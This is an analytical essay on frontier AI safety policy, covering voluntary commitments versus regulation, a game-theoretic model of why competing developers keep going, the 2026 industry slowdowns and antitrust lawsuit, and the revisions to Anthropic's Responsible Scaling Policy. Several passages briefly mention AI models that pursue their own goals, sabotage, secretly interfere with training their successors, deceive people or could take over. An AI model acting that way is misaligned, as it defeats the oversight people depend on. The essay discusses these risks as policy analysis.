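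A month later, with the bill amended, Anthropic (2024) wrote that linking the protocols to liability created "real incentives", although it still disliked some of the provisions for enforcement before any harm occurred. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* later argued that a legal duty to publish frameworks would standardise good practices "without setting them in stone", and would prevent developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. Such a duty would let developers revise their frameworks but not stop publishing them, though it would not by itself prevent them from publishing weaker ones.

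### Voluntary first or voluntary instead

The words "for now" in the conclusion can be read in two ways: companies should go first while everyone learns what a sensible law would require, or they should go on making their own rules instead of having such a law. Almost all the leading proponents of these policies meant that companies should go first.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient" and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It revised this wording a month after publication because readers had worried that it was proposing a substitute. Even under its suggested escape clause, a developer that carried on because its competitors were reckless would tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. It would also push for limits on every developer, including itself.

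Christiano, who contributed much of the thinking behind these policies, took the same view in 2023. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold. But he expected patchy adoption and inadequate oversight if they stayed voluntary, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would choose. He also thought a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating. He supported company policies partly because he believed they made regulation easier, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had believed they made it harder.

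*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) set out the most detailed sequence from voluntary commitments to law. Companies would commit to stop scaling their models at specified capabilities, and governments would then base "hard regulation" on these commitments. By the time models might be able to take over, researchers would have learned to check what was going on inside them, and the law would require models to pass such a check before companies could continue scaling. Hubinger thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of firms had accepted a standard and the rest were going ahead without it. One reader replied in early 2025 that he saw no likely path to 80 percent of firms having reasonable policies in time. In 2026 Hubinger said that the plan had always depended heavily on the policies becoming regulation. He now thought this was extremely unlikely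 and that people should therefore expect less from the plan.

Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment gave a rough timetable. For one or two years, more companies would publish commitments and find out which were practical. Formal standards and outside audits would follow, and after perhaps two years policymakers could start writing the proven parts into law. He thought it was too early to prescribe specific commitments, but wrote that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves.

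Looking back in 2026, he wrote that company policies had been meant to put pressure on developers to build safeguards, to serve as a testbed for regulation, and to spread a shared understanding of the risks. A voluntary pause across the industry, he wrote, had never been a core goal. Many people had understood the policies differently, with some reason. METR had written in 2023 that, if the tests were accurate enough, people should expect these commitments to halt development where dangerous capabilities appeared. The two statements are compatible if governments were supposed to make the halt apply to everyone, but in that case the plan depended on regulation.

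Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent. Early airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, and these later became the basis for federal regulation. He sees AI on the same path, from individual company policies to joint commitments with governments and then to common practice. If companies ignore the common practice, or it proves inadequate, legislators can make it law. Courts may use it sooner, because they often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with similar companies.

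He doubted, though, that AI would allow enough time. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, whereas AI systems regularly go from guessing at a task to outperforming people within two or three years. He also shared the worry behind the first-critical-try view. A dam collapse that killed 78 people in Austin, Pennsylvania, in 1911 led to the state's first dam safety law, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to pass laws afterward. In any case, aviation is a precedent only for letting companies go first, since the industry eventually came under a regulator.

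Anyone who argues that voluntary commitments should replace regulation must also assume that something else will keep companies careful indefinitely. Existing law does this to some extent. US regulators fined a political consultant $6 million under a 1991 statute for using a cloned voice of President Biden in automated calls to voters. Liability could deter companies further, but only up to the amount they can pay. No AI developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, which had cost the world $13.8 trillion in output by 2024, according to an estimate cited in the Carnegie Endowment paper.

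Letting companies go first is much easier to defend, but its supporters need to say when the first stage ends. Karnofsky's two years ended in September 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months, a deadline that passed in April 2026. Some governments now require developers to publish frameworks, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer considers that enough. According to Developments Today's *Anthropic is shifting from transparency to enforcement*, he argued in a 2026 essay for binding audits and for an agency with the power to block systems that pose unacceptable risk. Defenders of voluntary rules could answer that the premises still hold because nobody yet knows how to make the next generation of models safe, but that may be true of every generation, in which case the first stage would never end.

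Letting companies go first may also keep some measures from becoming law. Karnofsky observed in 2026 that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do than what no company does. Classifiers and published frameworks can become legal requirements this way, because companies have shown that they can live with them. A long halt that lets competitors catch up is much less likely to become common practice, so a legislature that waits for companies to go first may never require one.

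## Why competition makes it costly to stop

A long halt is unlikely to become common practice because the developer that halts bears the losses while its competitors gain. The same incentive can keep a developer going after it has found a failure and understood how serious it is. This can happen even if nobody in the company is reckless, because most of the harm would fall on other people and a competitor might not stop.

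### The price of stopping alone

Suppose two developers, Northgate and Southmere, are about equally advanced, and each has found a similar fault in its newest model. If Northgate stops to repair the fault while Southmere continues, Northgate loses customers and staff worth 10 units. If both stop, neither falls behind the other, and each loses only 2 units from the delay.

Continuing with a faulty model has a 5 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. Northgate would bear only 50 of that, mostly through lawsuits and lost business, and everyone else would bear the other 950. Northgate's expected cost of continuing is therefore 5 percent of 50, or 2.5. The expected cost to society as a whole is 5 percent of 1,000, or 50.

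If Northgate expects Southmere to continue, it compares 2.5 with 10 and continues too. Southmere reasons the same way. Their models then carry a total expected harm of 100, which the companies could have avoided at a combined cost of 4.

A penalty can make stopping the better choice for Northgate. If a regulator is certain to fine it for continuing, any fine above 7.5 is enough, because continuing then costs Northgate more than the 10 it would lose by stopping. If the regulator catches only half of such breaches, the fine must exceed 15. Liability could have the same effect, but Northgate would have to bear more than 200 of the 1,000 before it would stop alone.

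Better evidence of danger helps less than one might hope, because as long as Northgate bears only 50 of the harm, it loses less by stopping alone than by continuing only if the chance of harm exceeds 20 percent. In the grey zone, the company may be unable to tell a 5 percent chance from a 20 percent chance.

If the same fine applies to both companies, both stop and neither pays it. Each loses 2 by stopping, which is less than the 2.5 it could expect to lose if both continued. So a developer that cared only about its own interests could still want a law that punishes it for continuing, as long as the law also covers its competitor.

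### What the rival would do

Northgate's choice may change if Southmere might stop as well. It then matters whether Northgate would gain anything by being the only one to continue, for instance by taking Southmere's customers. These are Northgate's expected costs:

| Northgate's choice | If Southmere continues | If Southmere stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 2 |
| Continue, with no gain from continuing alone | 2.5 | 2.5 |
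| Continue, with a gain of 3 from continuing alone | 2.5 | −0.5 |

When continuing alone brings no gain, Northgate would stop if it were sure that Southmere would too, because its loss would be 2 instead of 2.5. If Southmere stops with probability *q*, Northgate's average loss from stopping is 10 − 8*q*, which is below 2.5 only when *q* is above about 94 percent. Even a sincere promise is not enough if Northgate still sees a one-in-ten chance that Southmere will continue. Voluntary promises can work in this situation if someone can check them. A domestic law might need to do little more than give inspectors access, and an international agreement would depend more on verification than on punishment.

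With a gain of 3, continuing alone now leaves Northgate slightly better off than before, so it does best to continue whether or not Southmere stops. The same is true of Southmere, although both companies would rather both stop than both continue. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a bare promise is worth little in it because each company is tempted to break its promise even if it knows the other will keep its own. The temptation is weaker when the same companies face this choice repeatedly, since a company that cheats can expect retaliation, but a developer that hopes to win the race outright may not worry about that.

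A domestic law solves the dilemma if it covers both companies. A fine above 7.5 makes each company stop whatever the other does. A fine between 2.5 and 7.5 only removes the incentive to continue if the other stops, so each company still has to be confident that the other will stop. If Southmere is in another country, the two governments need an agreement with heavy penalties for cheating.

Southmere might also continue whatever Northgate does, and refuse even a deal that would bind both companies. A small disagreement about the risk is enough to cause this. If Southmere puts the chance of harm at 3 percent instead of 5, its expected loss from continuing is 1.5, so it would rather both companies continue than both stop. If Northgate then promises to stop, it loses 10 and Southmere continues anyway. A domestic law still works if it covers Southmere, though Southmere will oppose it. If Southmere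 is abroad, the law can stop only Northgate. To reach an international agreement, negotiators would have to offer Southmere's government something it wants more than the lead, or persuade it that the danger is greater than it thinks.

When Karnofsky defended Anthropic's revised policy in February 2026, he wrote that the AI race did not fit the prisoner's dilemma. He believed that some companies not far behind the leaders, which he declined to name, would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity and not as a warning. If a company paused to raise the alarm, he expected it to look deluded and its competitors to find it easier to recruit and raise money. He still thought that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, and he did not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if a pause across the industry looked possible.

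If each company's fault causes its own separate harm, Northgate's stop is good for society even if Southmere carries on, since it removes an expected harm of 50 at a cost of 10. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face came out of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI could have prevented it by stopping them, whatever its competitors were doing. But if the danger comes from a kind of model that somebody will soon build anyway, Northgate's stop delays the danger by no more than Northgate's lead, and a less careful company may build one first. Karnofsky's case against stopping unilaterally seems much stronger for dangers of that kind.

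### Commitments with a penalty attached

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of such a race. Developers compete in pairs for a large prize, such as market dominance, that takes many rounds of work to reach. In each round a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. A developer that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best, and the researchers calculated which behaviour would prevail in the long run.

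Whether developers skip precautions depends on how much doing so multiplies their speed (*s*) and the probability that it leads to disaster (*p*). When the final prize is large enough to outweigh everything earned along the way, two careless developers do better than two careful ones if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. But a careless developer also beats a careful one to the prize, so carelessness spreads as long as 3*s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. Between these limits, developers skip precautions even though all of them would be better off taking them. If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent.

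One remedy is to punish everybody who skips precautions. In the model, if punishment is effective and takes few resources, it also suppresses fast development at lower risks, where moving fast benefits the developers as a group. A regulator could avoid this problem by punishing only when the risk is high, but early in the life of a technology it rarely knows how high the risk is.

Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit. Before a race, two developers can agree to take precautions, and the agreement holds only if both accept it. If one then breaks the agreement, either the other developer or an outside institution slows the violator down. A developer that punishes a violator also slows itself. Nobody punishes a developer that never agreed.

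When the risk was low, most developers stayed out of agreements and moved fast. At the lower end of the range of risk where carelessness hurts everyone, a conditional strategy did best. Developers using it commit, keep their word to others who commit, and punish those who cheat, but they skip precautions when competing with anyone who refuses to commit. This prevents a developer that stays out from exploiting a careful rival, so it gains much less by continuing alone. Where punishment was not very efficient, agreements reduced carelessness more than punishment alone did, although some developers still cheated. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

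Developers in this model choose whether to make a commitment, but once they sign, someone else can penalise them for breaking it, so the commitment is binding. The safety frameworks that companies published from 2023 onwards gave nobody the power to penalise a breach. Han and colleagues suggested that damage to a developer's reputation might serve as the penalty, but this works only if outsiders can tell that the developer has broken its commitment.

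The model also leaves out the people who would suffer most. In the model, a disaster wipes out only the careless developer's own gains, so carelessness can count as the best outcome for the group even at a 30 percent risk of disaster. In Northgate's case, 95 percent of the harm falls on others. Letting developers stay out of the agreement without punishment might suit a race in which they risk only their own money, but it would be a poor rule for a race that could cause a pandemic.

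### The slowdowns of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help slow automated AI development. *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (AFP, 2026) reports that Amodei was among them. The signatories described the same problem as Northgate's, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

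Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September. In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, because the models of the time were too weak to act coherently by themselves or to deceive people on any scale. Sharma (2026) explained in *From AI race to AI brakes* that by 2026 Amodei thought current systems provided much more evidence of how they fail. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially. Someone who holds the iterative view can easily accept this argument, since extra time is more useful when there are failures to study.

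Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival companies backed Dario Amodei within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but thought the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, he would consider the effort an attempt at regulatory capture.

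The dare is a weaker test of companies' sincerity than Sacks implied. A company in Northgate's position can sincerely want a rule that covers everyone and still refuse to go first. But an insincere company would say the same thing, and the rivals gave up almost nothing by agreeing publicly. Their statements are therefore only weak evidence against Karnofsky's view that some companies would keep going.

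Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. In his view, democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead China, because any further slowing would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

Amodei says the US lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is shorter than most of the extra time he hoped for. Gaining the rest of that time would require China to slow down as well or fall further behind, and he wants the United States to pursue both through safety talks and chip export controls. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei allows and that competition from China is not such a strong objection to slowing down. Chinese state media gave little sign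 that China wanted to join. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* that China Daily compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

Anthropic announced a slowdown of its own on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

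The company also planned to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research would be exempt. Dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

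### Were the stops expensive enough to matter?

A voluntary stop is evidence against the reasoning in the Northgate example only if stopping costs the company more than continuing would, because Northgate would willingly stop whenever doing so cost less than 2.5.

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may have mattered less than that suggests. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical blog post, points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. The company released one model ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more on 9 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that lost six weeks of every year would still advance nearly 1.8 times as fast as before.

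Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or decide when the delay should end. The critic at Tech Trenches still believed that some delay had occurred, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its October investor prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but the rise is poor evidence of whether investors thought the delay would cost the company anything. They had known about the delay since before the shares began trading on 19 November, so the price probably already reflected it. The company was also about to join several global share indexes, which obliged index funds to buy the stock that day.

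The 14-day wait seems even less of a burden, and Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference between the two periods fits the example fairly well, since a company that accepts a short wait on its own may accept a long one only if its competitors must wait too.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model earlier in the year is harder to dismiss. The company held Mythos back from February to June because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", which is a large loss if competitors are only a few months behind. But Anthropic limited the model's release without halting development, and members of a security consortium had access to a preview.

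OpenAI's pauses in training were also costly, by the company's own account. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. But these decisions came after the break-in at Hugging Face, when another failure could have brought lawsuits and new laws. In the example, the threat of lawsuits and new laws raises Northgate's share of the harm. If that share rises from 50 to 250, continuing costs Northgate 12.5, and it stops even if Southmere does not. A company that stops after a scandal may therefore be doing so only because it would now bear more of the harm itself.

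Amodei (2026) objects to the theory for a different reason. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition also rewards caution, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

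This could reduce what a company loses by stopping alone. However, a good reputation would have to make up more than 7.5 of the 10 that Northgate stands to lose. That is plausible for a new filter or a six-week delay, but hard to believe for a halt long enough to let a rival take the lead. Amodei does not rely on reputation alone either. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

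The stops of 2026 show that leading companies will give up something for safety without a government order, but a real test would be whether a developer that had suffered no public disaster would stay stopped while a competitor overtook it. Neither Anthropic's delay nor OpenAI's pauses had gone that far by the end of November.

### An agreement that may be illegal

A developer that needs to be 94 percent sure of its rival would want to talk to it. Such talks are legally risky in the United States because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

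On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions. Their evidence includes the employees' letter and the public statements of 12 September. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

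Individual accountability is weak protection when most of the harm falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. But the plaintiffs' concern about agreements is reasonable. In the example, a company that stops loses 2 with an agreement instead of 10 without one, because the agreement protects each company from the other's competition. Companies that only wanted to compete less could make the same agreement and say it was for safety.

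Lawyers could challenge a pact on pacing AI development under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. They could treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Federal guidelines once described which collaborations were legally safe, but the government withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

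Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

Officials were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any company with a specific concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy under which companies can share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration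 And Antitrust* cautions that this policy does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The policy could help one developer warn others about a failure, but it would not let them agree to stop.

Each developer can still promise on its own to stop, but it must then guess what its competitors will do. A law requiring every developer to stop at the same threshold would not depend on an agreement between them, and even the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

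## Revised thresholds: learning from experience or retreat

Until a law sets common thresholds, a developer can rewrite its own stopping rule. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, citing competition as the main reason for the largest revision. The texts of these revisions and the events that prompted them help show whether the company was learning from experience or retreating.

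### How the promise to pause disappeared

The first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The one narrow exception was an "extreme emergency", in which the company might loosen its restrictions, for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe by scaling recklessly and AI could help stop it.

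The second version, of October 2024, broadened this exception into an escape clause. Williams and Freund record that the clause applied if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The other developer no longer had to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. But the clause was in a footnote, and the company still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection.

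Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits that description. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promised unconditionally to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights became a recommendation, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations unilaterally.

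Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic previously began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

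Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer, has adopted the same terms. If Southmere is a year behind, Northgate must wait. If Southmere is level with it and equally careful, Northgate must match Southmere's safeguards. If Southmere is three months behind and careless, neither promise applies, and Northgate will feel the most pressure to keep going.

Version 3.0 replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for improving safeguards. These goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic said it would grade its progress publicly and try not to weaken a goal merely because the company could not achieve it.

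Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, must also approve.

Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Cyber operations had been an ability under assessment, never a formal category. Although the policy no longer mentioned them, Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint that spring was withholding its Mythos model from general release because of what the model could do to software.

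### Tightening and loosening

Anthropic published four more versions in the five months after February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, includes a log of every revision. The main changes since the first version are:

| Version | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Broader escape clause; full tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for automated AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
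| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause commitment; stronger security only recommended | Risk Reports, Roadmap and some outside review |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling researchers' productivity clearly does not meet the research threshold | Company says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too |
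| 3.2, April 2026 | | Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Model must replace scarce experts to meet the threshold for novel weapons | That threshold now covers weapons about as deadly as Covid-19, not only far deadlier ones |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady progress does not meet the research threshold; fewer staff see full Risk Reports | Company must disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report |

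The entries differ greatly in importance, though about as many tighten the commitments as loosen them. Most of the tightening concerns what Anthropic must publish and who may check it, while most of the loosening concerns what the company must do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

The May 2025 revision shows how hard it can be to classify even a small change as learning or retreat. Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological danger came from many users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. This is a sensible argument about how an attack would happen, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it first had to meet the standard.

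OpenAI also added an escape clause to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. This clause is stricter than Anthropic's from 2024 because it applies only after a competitor releases a system, but OpenAI alone decides whether each condition is met. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks.

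Google DeepMind has been vaguer. Under its framework, its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, but it doesn't specify how far behind the others would have to be. The September 2025 version mostly tightened the framework, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extending safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research.

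### Was it a promise?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed revision, and that the 2024 version stated that competitors' behaviour might change what the company did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected some readers to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens, but thought this was mistaken.

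Critics say that Anthropic's own staff created it. They include Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. In the forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled talking to Anthropic employees about whether the company had once promised not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Many disputed that it had, but in almost every conversation they contrasted any such vague promise with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment, and told the critic to "absolutely hold Anthropic accountable" to it. Someone in the discussion also questioned Karnofsky's consistency, since he had written the paper that explained if-then commitments to policymakers. A third participant, or perhaps the same one, thought Karnofsky personally had been clear and consistent throughout.

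Williams and Freund, who are sympathetic to the revision, largely agree with the critics on this point. They write that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger TheZvi also asks whether the company benefited from people who reacted to its promises. Someone may have taken a job there, or decided not to campaign for a law, because of what the policy seemed to guarantee, and a footnote does little to help them. TheZvi also notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

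The critics argue more broadly that a rule does not bind a company that can change it at will. This goes a little too far, since Anthropic needed a year to produce the third version of its policy and activated its ASL-3 safeguards while the old rule was still in force. But Anthropic did not keep the rule when it faced the prospect of a very expensive pause. It explained in February that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", so the pause commitment lapsed without ever having forced a long pause.

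The timing can also count in the company's favour, because a developer that gives notice in advance treats people better than one that raises its objections only on the day it crosses the threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition was a reason to change the policy, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors.

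### GovAI's change of mind

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. A pause would also have shown publicly that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if Anthropic used it to conclude that the risk is unacceptably high and then defend deployment.

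They also worried that some of the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might use its revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable in return. They thought Anthropic could have made additional unconditional commitments without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it deployed models above a certain capability.

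They became more positive after studying the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its commitment and paused, but by its own reasoning it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, but that would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was very likely.

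They also valued the revision. No other leading company gave such a structured explanation of why it went ahead with a model, and the reports would cover models that the public never sees. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost. They concluded that whether the revision did good overall would depend on how the company carried it out and how others responded.

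Their preference for candour over an unkept promise is reasonable if those were the only options. But all three leave Anthropic with all four powers. The company could also have required an outside body's approval for any use of the escape clause, which would have made it less tempted to argue that its models added little risk. Version 3.2 moved slightly in that direction by letting the Trust demand an outside review, though the Trust still cannot order a stop under the policy.

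### The pressure on risk assessment

Karnofsky's main argument for seeing the revision as learning was that the old rule distorted judgement, because declaring a threshold crossed might mean declaring a pause. The threshold for automated AI research is a good place to look for this distortion, since crossing it would have had burdensome consequences and nobody could measure well whether it had been crossed.

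In the 2025 versions, this danger had two thresholds. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

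The company did take some steps to address the danger. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly beyond a certain level, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one on 10 February. Version 3.0 also added a threshold for models that could secretly interfere with the training of their successors. But the company removed an obligation tied to a fairly modest ability just as it was losing confidence that the obligation did not apply.

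The remaining threshold was for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had rewritten this twice by July. AI capabilities must now improve at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. A model also reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

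The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose progress once ran at 10 units a year and would now have fallen to 4 without AI, perhaps because the easy improvements have run out. With AI tools, it is 9. The tools have more than doubled progress, from 4 to 9, but the threshold has not been met because 9 is less than twice the earlier rate of 10. Anthropic considered such cases and decided that they should not count, because a slowdown from other causes might keep offsetting AI's contribution. The threshold is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

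Outside reviewers were not always satisfied with how the company applied these definitions. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the first Risk Report, of February 2026, adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The second Risk Report, in August, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from the unredacted version that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. The published statement was true, but people who read only the public report could not have known how close the figure was to 2.

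METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not, though others disagreed. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that the threshold already looked crossed by the autumn. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Because the threshold is exactly 2, a measurement this uncertain cannot settle much, and whoever has the power to judge whether the threshold has been crossed has a great deal of discretion.

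Anthropic then declared the threshold met without waiting for a finished model that clearly met it, which Karnofsky had said the new policy would make easier. In a filing for its stock market listing on 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it announced in another filing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

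This is the best evidence so far that removing an expensive consequence makes a company more candid. But the declaration came in a document in which a misleading statement can bring lawsuits, so the law on selling shares may have contributed as much to this candour as the revised policy did. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had also warned in its first filing, in October, that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and in the 2 November filing it admitted that this had already happened.

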